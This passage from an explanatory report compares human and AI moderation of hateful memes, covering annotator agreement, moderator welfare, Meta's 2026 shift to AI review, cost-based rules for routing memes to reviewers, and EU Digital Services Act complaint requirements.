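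In both cases, the Board considered information outside the image. The curtain user's profile and the Squidward user's replies made their intentions much clearer. Meta assessed the words "I am a transphobe" only after the Board selected the case. The Board suggested that Meta's software could use such statements when choosing which reports to send to a person.

Finally, the Board has to give reasons for its decisions, but Meta doesn't require its ordinary reviewers to record why they leave a post up. As a result, nobody could find out why one of them cleared the Squidward meme in 2023. The moderators who reviewed the "two buttons" meme each named a rule, which made their disagreement visible. A short note on every decision to leave a reported meme up would take time, but it could show whether the reviewer had missed a reference, misunderstood the joke or followed a bad guideline.

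Even with these advantages, the Board split over the "two buttons" meme and over both posts about immigration. In 2021, the majority argued that satire would lose some of its effect if people had to declare their intent. In 2025, the majority wanted people who write about immigrants and crime to make clear that they don't mean most immigrants. More information can make a post's meaning clearer, but the members also disagreed about whether the person who posts a meme or the people it might be attacking should bear the risk when it remains ambiguous.

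## Do human reviewers judge memes better than AI?

The Oversight Board's cases can't show whether people or software make more mistakes. That requires a test in which both judge the same memes. In the few such tests, people have usually done better, sometimes only slightly. But they had far more time than a platform's reviewers get, and they often disagreed with each other.

### People and models on the same posts

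The trained annotators Kiela and colleagues tested on Facebook's collection are still about a percentage point ahead of the best small model. Even people unfamiliar with memes did better than the best model on MemeReaCon's Reddit posts. Neither test used a platform's own moderators, and the studies that compare models with professionals mostly leave memes out.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. The models answered questions such as whether a video features alcohol. Answering such questions mostly takes recognition, with little of the interpretation that a meme requires.

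The reviewers had an F1 of 0.98, and the best models, two versions of Gemini 2.0, had 0.91. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly fewer of the 823 risky videos than the reviewers did (about 19, compared with 25) but wrongly flagged many more of the other 677 (about 154, compared with 13). Running the model on the whole set cost $56, or about 4 cents a video, while the reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video.

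The reviewers' score is probably too high. A senior colleague calculated it by checking a sample of their answers, and someone who starts from a colleague's answer may let a doubtful one stand. The models were scored against the same reviews, so a model was marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with a reviewer whose mistake went unnoticed. In one case, the colleague noticed that a reviewer had wrongly decided that a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, didn't involve death or injury. All six models had classified it correctly.

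Some of the models' errors on videos resemble their errors on memes. Two models classified a video about a lawn care company, titled "grass dealer", as drug-related. The models also did worse on videos that weren't in English.

More recent comparisons use Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could identify posts that were rude by Bluesky's definition. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84 to 91% of the posts. Two of the researchers also labelled the posts, and they agreed with each other and with the moderators on 83 to 92%. A model therefore disagreed with the moderators about as often as another person would. But the test excluded posts with images, so it doesn't show whether the models could connect a picture with its caption.

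Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, did include images. They judged 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts to be unsafe. Bluesky's own system, which combines software with human moderators, had caught only about three of them. Gemini 3.5 caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15 harmless posts, for an F1 score of 0.60 compared with Bluesky's 0.22. Both scores are rough because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts.

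Most of the posts that Bluesky missed had probably never reached a moderator, so this doesn't mean that Gemini 3.5 has better judgement than one. The 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled are a better test of judgement. The researchers considered 84% of those unsafe, so they thought the other 16% were labelled by mistake. Some of these labels came from software and others from people, and there is no separate score for memes. Running Gemini 3.5 on all 4,000 posts in the study cost at most $49, or just over a cent per post.

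Models can match people on average and still make too many mistakes to work alone. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested classifiers and GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages. In every language, full automation would have either removed many harmless tweets or missed a large share of the hate speech. People can't do all the work either. In a simulation where software ranked the tweets and people reviewed the worst ones first, preventing most of the exposure to hateful tweets took about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

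### How often people agree about a meme

The value of a score against human labels depends on the labels, so it matters how often people agree on them. The percentage of images they agree on can be misleading. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated hateful images of humanlike animals and other characters, two annotators agreed on 96% of the images. But they gave nearly all the images the same label, so they would have agreed on about 91% by chance.

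Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For *AnimalFarm*, (0.96 − 0.91) / (1 − 0.91) is about 0.56, much lower than the raw agreement of 96%. Annotators disagreed mainly about ambiguous details, such as a choice of colour, and rarely about images containing a noose.

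Three papers report similar statistics for memes: *MemeCLIP* (2024), which introduced the PrideMM collection; *MOMENTA* (2021), which covers harmful memes about COVID-19 and US politics; and *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024), for which people in five countries judged the same memes.

| Memes | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic memes (Kmainasi and colleagues) | Hateful or not | 0.91 |
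| PrideMM (*MemeCLIP*) | Hateful or not | 0.74 |
| Facebook's collection (Kiela and colleagues) | How hateful | 0.68 |
| COVID-19 and US politics (*MOMENTA*) | How harmful | 0.68 for both |
| Memes in five languages (Bui and colleagues) | Hateful or not, within each country | 0.39 to 0.47 |

The papers use three different statistics, so small differences between the rows mean little. But if half the memes in a collection are hateful, a kappa of 0.68 means that two annotators agree on about 84% of the memes. The trained annotators and the best small model both had an accuracy very close to that on Facebook's test.

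Agreement between reviewers can improve a lot without any of them learning more about memes. When *MOMENTA*'s annotators first judged how harmful 200 practice memes were, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.24 for the COVID-19 memes and 0.27 for the political ones. After they discussed their disagreements and judged the same memes again, kappa rose to about 0.70. The discussion probably gave them a shared idea of what "harmful" meant, although some of them may have given in to a more confident colleague.

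High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. All three reviews of the Polish curtain meme, for example, reached the same wrong verdict. Agreement can also depend on the question. The annotators of the Arabic memes almost always agreed on whether a meme was hateful, but their kappa was only 0.67 when they classified harmless memes as humour, sarcasm or something else.

### How background changes the verdict

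Bui and colleagues translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judged whether each meme was hateful, reading it in their own language, and the majority decided that country's label. On average, two countries agreed on 74% of the memes. The United States and India agreed on only 67%, and all five countries agreed on 44%. Americans labelled 51% of the memes as hateful, compared with 63% for the Chinese annotators.

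Nationality explains only part of this disagreement. When Bui and colleagues drew two groups of five people at random from all the countries, the groups reached the same verdict on only 79% of the memes.

Annotators from different countries can disagree about a meme because some of them lack background knowledge. Only the German annotators considered a meme with the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints over New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which started a fierce argument about refugees. An American who learned this might well consider the meme hateful too.

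More often, the difference seems to be about values. Seven people with ties to both India and the United States explained why people in the two countries had disagreed about particular memes. About 54% of their explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities, and 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that don't exist in the other country. Background notes could help with unfamiliar history, politics or stereotypes, but probably not with differences in social norms or sensitivity.

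People within one country also judge content differently. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters found online comments more toxic than other raters did. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares human and AI labels for TikTok comments about immigrants, warns that its six annotators' political leanings could have influenced how they interpreted the comments.

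Replacing people with a model doesn't remove this problem. Bui and colleagues tested five vision-language models in 50 combinations of model, language and type of input. In 42 of them, the models' verdicts were closest to the American labels. Using the local language made little difference. Those models are from 2024 or earlier, but Wang, Ren and colleagues also found in 2026 that models drifted towards Western norms when judging memes from other cultures.

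### What "accuracy" means when people disagree

In most tests, a model's answer counts as correct if it matches a label, so accuracy measures how often the model agrees with whoever chose the labels. Bui and colleagues used the majority label from ordinary people in each country, while Chou and colleagues used labels from a platform's moderators. A researcher could instead ask the people a meme mocks, and the same model would get a different score.

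Majority votes have an odd effect on disputed memes. Suppose that 60% of qualified people would call a certain kind of meme hateful, and that three of them vote on each one. If $q$ is the share who would call it hateful, the chance that the panel does so is

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.6$, this is about 65%, so a model that always labels these memes "hateful" would match the panel about 65% of the time. A single qualified person would match it only 53% of the time, because that person would label them "not hateful" in 40% of cases.

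The model understands the memes no better than the person does, but it scores higher because it always gives the more popular answer. This could be useful to a platform that wants predictable decisions, but the people who disagreed with the panel weren't necessarily mistaken. A claim that AI makes fewer mistakes than people is hard to interpret unless we know how many of those "mistakes" were minority opinions.

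One remedy is to report disputed cases separately, as *The Gray Area* (2026) does for decisions by Reddit moderators. Another is to measure something other than correctness. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, showed 1,854 people and six reasoning models pairs of invented social media posts and asked which of the two was more likely to break a hate speech policy. None of the pairs had an official right answer.

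When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to decide, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. People and models seem to find the same kinds of choice difficult. For individual decisions, though, the correlation between how long a person took and how much reasoning a model wrote was weak, at 0.15 to 0.19. The study doesn't show that people and models would make good decisions, and its posts imitated ordinary hate speech rather than memes.

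### Ten to thirty seconds

The annotators in these studies aren't a good guide to how well reviewers do at work. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands of decisions in a shift. A moderator can understand the insult about the skunk in that time, but can't find out what happened in Knin in 1995.

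Reviewers also have too little time to check the rules. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's policies, which would take nearly two hours to read at 240 words a minute. Reviewers therefore have to work from memory, while a model can process the relevant policy again for every post.

Platforms usually outsource this work. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang et al., 2026) describes how Kenya, Ghana and Tunisia became centres for companies that moderate mainly for Western platforms and users. Sama, which began moderating for Facebook in 2019, hired people across sub-Saharan Africa and moved them to Kenya. This can work well for memes from the moderators' home countries, but a reviewer in Nairobi may not know enough about Polish politics to understand a joke about an election there. Moderators told researchers and journalists that they couldn't skip posts, even very graphic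 ones, and sometimes had to watch videos at double speed.

Moderating content harms many of the people who do it. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, and 55% had severe or moderate-to-severe psychological distress. The figure was 78% for Meta's moderators and 47% for TikTok's. However, all the Meta moderators had left the job, while more than half of TikTok's were still doing it. Former moderators were more distressed in general, so the difference between the companies may be smaller than it looks. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, which might have attracted people with bad experiences.

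In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors, mostly in Asia and Latin America, and studied a small group in the United States. In both groups, about 26% had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% had probable depression. For comparison, the paper cites a PTSD figure of about 4% for people exposed to potentially traumatic events in general.

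The American part of the study compared moderators with data labellers and technical support workers, using clinical interviews as well as questionnaires. The moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. The interviews make this better evidence than a survey alone, but the group had only 45 people and, judging by the percentages, just 19 were moderators.

OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, lists desensitisation and detachment among the effects on reviewers. Both could affect their decisions as well as their health, since someone who has seen hundreds of cruel jokes in a day may stop noticing how cruel they are.

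This harm is a strong reason to let software handle videos of murder and child abuse, but a weaker reason to stop people from reviewing memes, most of which are far less graphic. Removing the worst images also wouldn't solve the whole problem. Gauthier and colleagues linked depression to a poor workplace culture, and the moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed complained of low pay, expired work permits and wellness programmes that didn't help.

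### Meta's move to AI review

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026), published on 19 March, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years" and rely less on outside companies. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied Meta with moderators. Meta promised that people would keep making the riskiest decisions, such as those about reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts.

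By June the change was going much faster. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that AI already did half of Meta's content review and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. These figures are shares of the review work, not of the staff, as the headline implies. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the goal applies to "specific content formats", and MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the plan covers ads as well as posts. It is uncertain how much of the 90% consists of memes.

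In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a "mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints. The AI systems have trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. Some teams have lost so many people that employees call them "skeleton teams", and users find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

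Meta rejected this. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing the rules, and found 10% more violations. The two figures are better evidence together than alone, because just lowering a threshold would normally find more violations but also cause more mistakes.

### Does the 13% include memes?

Meta hasn't said how well the new systems judge memes. The detailed results in its March announcement are for other tasks. AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did with over 60% fewer mistakes, and helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. In these tasks, a model can check more details than a person has time for, such as whether a web address matches a shop's logo, but checking such details rarely reveals what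 a meme means.

An average can improve while the results for memes get worse. Suppose that reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, of which 100 are about memes:

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, solicitation and impersonation | 900 | 720 |
| Memes | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

In this invented case, AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more mistakes about memes. The real figures could equally include an improvement on memes. Readers could tell only if Meta published separate results for memes, with the languages, the sample sizes and who decided which answers were right.

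Meta says it compares an AI system with its most experienced reviewers before using it, and adopts it only if it consistently does better than current methods. This is a sensible test, and stricter than a comparison with typical reviewers. But if the experienced reviewers' answers are also the ones counted as correct, a model can do well by learning their habits, including any bad ones. For example, Meta's experts long treated an attack on a flag as an attack on a concept.

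In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. This figure is of little help in judging the accuracy of removals because it is a share of everything people posted, not of what Meta removed. If Meta removed 0.5% of all posts and 0.1% of all posts were wrongful removals, one removal in five would be a mistake. With hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, 0.1% could be hundreds of millions of posts. The figure is for late 2025, before the March announcement, and Meta reported that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

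The employees' accounts have different weaknesses. They don't include an error rate, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs have a reason to be critical. Staff who deal with complaints see the harmless posts that AI removes, but not the ones that a tired reviewer would have removed and AI left alone. The Oversight Board's cases show that reviewers made plenty of such mistakes before 2026.

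Some outside evidence suggests that account removals have risen. According to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But reports to such a group can also increase because more people have heard of it. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were wrong, whether AI was responsible, or whether any involved a meme.

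The complaint about other languages has more support. Levi and colleagues found the same weakness with videos, and general models also did badly on the Arabic memes that Kmainasi and colleagues collected. Meta may have trained its own systems on far more examples from these languages, so the results don't directly apply to them. Meta previously covered around 80 languages, and even a mediocre new system may be an improvement for a language in which it has no reviewers.

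### Other platforms

Majumdar and colleagues note that large platforms' disclosures under the EU's Digital Services Act show a growing reliance on automation. A company that automates more may still hire moderators. TikTok started moderation work in Kenya in August 2023, and Abdelkadir and colleagues found that the outsourcing company Teleperformance worked for both TikTok and Meta. On Reddit, human moderators work alongside bots in individual communities.

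Bluesky divides moderation between software and people by type of harm. Software from the company Hive labels pornography, nudity, graphic media and self-harm, while human moderators decide what is rude, intolerant or threatening. Hateful memes are most likely to fall into the categories that people handle, but their decisions often come late. In the data Chou and colleagues collected, more than 80% of the labels for rude, intolerant or threatening posts appeared at least a day after the post.

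## Which memes should go to a person, and to whom?

Bluesky leaves rude and threatening posts to human moderators, and Meta wants to keep people for its riskiest decisions. Whether this makes sense for memes depends on what the person is supposed to add. A reviewer might be there to interpret the meme correctly, to take responsibility for the decision, to hear the user's side, or to keep the rule under human control. Only the first of these purposes requires a person to look at many memes.

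### Four reasons to involve a person

People have usually interpreted memes better than AI in published tests, though sometimes only slightly. The smaller the gap, the weaker the case for sending memes to a person. If a model made fewer mistakes than people on some type of meme, that would be a reason to leave those memes to the model.

Large platforms also receive too many posts for people to check each one in advance, so they publish first and filter afterwards. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) quotes a remark that at Twitter "a one-in-a-million chance happens 500 times a day". That implies 500 million tweets a day, so even if 99.999% of them were harmless, 5,000 wouldn't be.

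A second argument is that someone must answer for the decision. A user whose joke is removed should be able to find out who decided that and why, and software can't be held responsible. But a reviewer who has 30 seconds to judge a meme marked "hateful, 0.93" will find it easiest to agree. *Strange Loops*, by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, distinguishes between people who are actually involved in an automated decision and people who only appear to be. Routine approval may be worse than open automation, because the user believes that someone considered the meme and the company can blame the reviewer.

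A platform could check for this by occasionally showing reviewers a wrong verdict and counting how often they overturn it, or by hiding the verdict until they have decided. It could also take responsibility for its software's decisions without having a person approve each one, if it records the reasons and corrects mistakes.

People affected by a decision may also deserve a hearing. A satirist can explain the joke, and someone the meme attacks can explain what it means to them. Many people would want a human to consider what they say even if a model were more accurate, so this reason for human review would remain if models improved.

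The outcome may depend on which moderator is on shift. The two moderators who reviewed the "two buttons" meme couldn't agree on which rule it broke. Still, inconsistent reviewers can correct many errors, as they did when Colombian users won 210 of 215 appeals over the police cartoon. Also, only people who ask for a hearing get one, which makes the scale problem much smaller.

Finally, people must set the standard and check how software applies it. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach argue in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that even a perfectly accurate classifier would have to apply some definition of what is offensive, and that any definition favours some groups over others. They worry that if the software works smoothly, people will stop arguing about the definition, much as few people now think about how spam filters define spam. Gillespie, in *Content moderation, AI, and the question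 of scale* (2020), doubts that platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta trains its moderation models on its reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers followed a guideline that treated an attack on a flag as an attack on a concept, a model could learn to do the same, and it would still score very well when tested against their decisions.

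Labelling a few thousand memes to set the standard exposes far fewer people to harm than reviewing millions, but it can still harm the people who do it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out that the workers who train moderation models face much the same conditions as moderators.

Human control doesn't guarantee a fair standard, either. Gorwa and colleagues describe a Facebook policy, written by people, that was meant to treat all racial groups equally but gave no protection to subgroups such as "black children".

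### A million memes

Suppose a platform receives a million memes, 1% of which break its rules. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless memes:

| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged memes break the rules. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 58,500 would take about 490 hours, or three months of full-time work for one person. Reviewing the whole million would take more than 8,000 hours.

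The review may be well worth the 490 hours. If reviewers wrongly remove 5% of the harmless memes they see and miss 10% of the violating ones, they will remove 2,475 harmless memes and 8,100 violating ones. Compared with automatically removing everything the classifier flags, that keeps up about 47,000 more harmless memes and 900 more violating ones. The 1,000 violating memes that the classifier missed never reach the queue, so reviewing the queue can't catch them.

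Human review is harder to staff at a company the size of Facebook. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Someone who spends 160 hours a month reviewing a post every 30 seconds gets through 19,200, about 0.5% of that share. If a classifier flagged posts at the same rate as in the table, it would flag 12 times as many as the reviewers could check.

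A more accurate classifier would make human review more practical, as well as less necessary. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless memes instead of 5%, the queue in the example would shrink to 18,900 memes, which would take 158 hours to review, and nearly half of those memes would break the rules.

People also don't have to judge every copy of a file. After a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, users tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Gorwa and colleagues report that software blocked about 1.2 million of these attempts before the video appeared. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all the attempts would have taken 12,500 hours. Blocking copies automatically is riskier for a picture such as Pepe the Frog, which people post for opposite reasons.

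### When is a review worth the cost?

A platform can use the harm from each kind of mistake to decide which memes to refer to a person. As before, let $C_r$ be the harm of a wrong removal, $C_l$ the harm of leaving a violating meme up, and $p$ the probability that the meme breaks the rules. The expected harm is $(1-p)C_r$ if the model removes the meme and $pC_l$ if it leaves the meme up. The model should choose the action with the lower expected harm.

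A person makes mistakes too. Let $e_r$ be the share of harmless memes that a reviewer removes and $e_l$ the share of violating ones that the reviewer leaves up. Let $c$ be the cost of the review itself, including pay, delay and any harm to the reviewer. The platform should refer the meme when

$$\min\big((1-p)\,C_r,\ p\,C_l\big) > (1-p)\,e_r C_r + p\,e_l C_l + c$$

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, either kind of mistake costs 20, and reviewers are wrong about 10% of memes of each kind. Referring a meme to a reviewer then has an expected cost of 2 + 1 = 3 units. Deciding without a reviewer has an expected cost of $20p$ or $20(1-p)$, whichever is smaller. That is more than 3 when $p$ is between 0.15 and 0.85, so the platform should refer memes in that range.

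The formula also gives the maximum value of a review. At $p = 0.5$, the expected loss from errors is 10 units for the model and 2 for the reviewer, so a review is worth up to 8 units. At $p = 0.1$, both losses are 2, so even a free review would gain nothing. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) calculate a similar break-even price for reviewing decisions in areas such as credit, fraud and medicine. They warn that fixed thresholds become unreliable when a model's probabilities are overconfident.

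Facebook described a version of this rule in 2018. According to Gorwa and colleagues, it automatically removed suspected terrorist posts only when the tool's confidence was high enough to make it more accurate than Facebook's reviewers. A model can be more accurate than a reviewer, though Gorwa and colleagues found this strange because one would expect the reviewers to provide the right answers. A model trained on many people's decisions can learn the usual answer and avoid some of the slips that one tired person makes, but it can't correct a mistake that most of those people share.

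*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tests this kind of rule on environmental data. When the penalty for a missed case was 5 units, referring cases to people led to a slightly higher average penalty than full automation (0.275 compared with 0.268 per case). When the penalty for a miss was 100, referral reduced the average by 78%. By the same logic, a platform might refer many of the memes that could be threats and few of those that could at worst be rude.

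The reviewers' accuracy mattered too. Without review, the system was right 92.7% of the time. In a simulation, adding reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised this to 93.6%, but reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. With reviewers who were right 70% of the time, it fell to 84.2%, even though the system accounted for their error rate and referred fewer cases.

A fixed range such as 0.15 to 0.85 also doesn't account for the length of the queue. During a riot, borderline memes may arrive much faster than people can review them, and by the time someone sees a call to join in, the riot may be over. Lykouris and Weng propose referring a post only if the harm a review could prevent over the post's remaining life outweighs the delay to other posts. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In the formula above, a longer queue raises $c$.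 They assume that reviewers always judge posts correctly, though, so their model probably overstates the value of referring memes.

A platform can also learn which posts to send to people. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) explains how a system can compare moderators' past answers with the correct labels, then send them the kinds of post they judge better than the model does. This avoids assuming one error rate for all memes, but someone still has to supply the correct labels, and qualified people often disagree about them.

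### When the model is confidently wrong

The referral rule is meant to catch the model's mistakes, but it depends on $p$, which comes from the same model. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The text on it reads "- 6 million", followed by a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model might flag that video because of Hitler alone. But if someone put the same text on a picture of a supermarket shelf, a model that doesn't know the code might give the meme a probability of 0.02.

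With the costs above, the model's score of 0.02 gives leaving the meme up an expected cost of only 0.4, far below the 3 units for sending it to a person. If the true probability that the meme is harmful is 0.95, the expected cost is 19. The platform could catch this meme by sending everything that scores 0.02 or more to a person, but that might include a large share of the site's harmless memes.

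Checking that the model's probabilities are right on average doesn't solve this. Even if exactly 2% of the memes that score 0.02 break the rules, that 2% could include every juice box meme. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls such confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". They can arise when the training data doesn't resemble the data the model is used on, and the model's confidence scores usually don't help to find them.

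Sarcasm and coded language seem especially likely to cause such errors. In a test on written comments, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that a moderation model could be confident about sarcastic and coded comments on which human raters were split. The model's confidence was still the best signal for choosing which automatic decisions to escalate to reduce costs. So a platform can save money by referring the memes its model is unsure about, but still miss many that people would disagree on. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) concludes that no single measure of uncertainty is reliable and combines several, including signals about why the model is uncertain. That should catch more errors, but a model may show no uncertainty about coded language that was missing from its training data.

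The platform therefore needs ways to find mistakes without relying on the model's score. One is to have people review a random sample, including memes that no tool flagged. In the example with a million memes, about 1 in 940 of the unflagged ones breaks the rules. A sample of 20,000 of these would take 167 hours to review and contain about 21 violating memes, so the estimate of how many the classifier missed would have a margin of error of about 40%.

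Random samples are good for estimating accuracy, precision and recall, but they may not reveal rare, confident errors, as Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*. The paper suggests also searching for predictions that look overconfident. If a random sample turned up one juice box meme, for example, reviewers could search for other posts with that emoji. They would still need to sample elsewhere, because the next code may be a different emoji.

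Reviewing only the memes that a model is unsure about also limits what the model can learn, because the other memes never get a human label. Lykouris and Weng reserve some of the reviewers' time for posts whose labels would teach the model most. They allow only one of these posts in the queue at a time so that urgent cases aren't crowded out.

User reports can reveal attacks that the model missed, because the people a meme targets often understand its coded meaning. But a hateful joke may go unreported in a group where everyone enjoys it, and people can organise to report satire they dislike. Reports also can't correct a mistake if software closes them before a person sees them, as happened with most reports about the Polish curtain meme.

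Appeals reveal the opposite mistake, when the platform removes harmless memes. They don't show how common it is, because many people never appeal, and someone whose joke the platform has only demoted may not know. A high success rate on appeals about an image is still a good reason to check every removal of that image.

### Choosing the right person

The referral formula can also help a platform choose between reviewers. Suppose a general contractor's review costs 1 unit and a specialist's costs 3, and any mistake costs 20. The specialist is wrong 5% of the time. The contractor is wrong about 10% of familiar jokes but 30% of jokes about another country's politics. The average cost of a decision, including mistakes, is then:

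| | Familiar joke | Foreign political joke |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Specialist | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The contractor is the better choice for the familiar joke, and the specialist for the foreign one. If the model gives the foreign joke a 30% chance of breaking the rules, leaving it up has an expected loss of 6. Sending it to the contractor would be worse than sending it to no one.

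General contractors are therefore best suited to memes that need little background, such as the insult about the skunk. They can review many of these quickly. For memes that depend on a dialect, a recent event or a local politician, a platform needs someone who knows the language and follows the culture closely. The model can help route these memes by identifying the language and the likely topic, even if it can't interpret the joke.

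Specialists are scarce, and they aren't always neutral. A Croatian reviewer and a Serbian one would both recognise the military operation behind the cartoon about Knin, but they might disagree about whether it celebrates a liberation or an expulsion. Asking both would cost more, but it could show the platform that the meme is disputed.

Volunteer moderators know their own communities. A moderator of a programming forum would see at once that "heap" in a meme is a programming term. Communities can also set stricter rules than the platform. Gilbert (2026) explains in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that AskHistorians, a Reddit forum that Gilbert helps to moderate, removes jokes and short answers to make room for detailed ones. Removing a harmless meme there isn't a mistake, because it follows the forum's rules.

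Volunteers make mistakes too. Gilbert says the AskHistorians team has banned real people it mistook for bots, and that some people wrongly accused of using AI have left the forum. The moderators are overworked, the work is stressful and they get little support. Platforms also can't always rely on a community's own judgement, because the moderators of a far-right group might understand a picture of Pepe in a Klan hood perfectly and enjoy it too.

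Appeal bodies can spend the most time on each case and can consult experts, but they can decide very few cases. They are most useful when a decision will affect many other memes, for example by showing that a rule is unclear or that a fingerprint shouldn't be in a database.

Even a well-chosen reviewer needs enough context to judge a meme. Gorwa and colleagues note that moderators usually can't tell whether someone who uses a slur belongs to the group it insults and is reclaiming the word. A reviewer can't determine this without also seeing the conversation or the poster's own explanation.

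### Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can remove a meme automatically, without a person reviewing it first, but it has to tell the user why and whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge.

A person must be involved at that stage, because Article 20(6), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, says platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not "solely on the basis of automated means". The platform has to give the user reasons for its decision and explain other options, such as going to an independent dispute settlement body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

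People who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. In the case of the Polish curtain meme, software closed two of the three appeals from users who wanted it removed. The rule didn't yet apply to Facebook when the meme appeared in April 2023. If it had, and the users had reported the meme as illegal, software couldn't have closed those appeals on its own.

The wording doesn't specify how long the staff must spend on a complaint, whether they must know the meme's cultural background, or whether one person can supervise thousands of decisions without looking at each meme. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may be relevant. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who always approves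 the model's answer would add little human judgement, though the ruling doesn't settle what the Digital Services Act requires.

### The positions of EFF, CyberWell and the Oversight Board

EFF asks for more than the EU rule requires. In July 2026, York and McSherry recommended on its behalf that human moderators decide all appeals and that users be able to explain the context of a post. They said automated tools should help moderators by flagging posts and deciding which are most urgent, not replace them. EFF also wants companies to audit their tools for bias, especially in languages with little training data. According to leaked Meta documents that EFF cites, the company's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure is several years old and concerns earlier tools, so it supports the case for audits more than it shows how Meta's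 present models perform.

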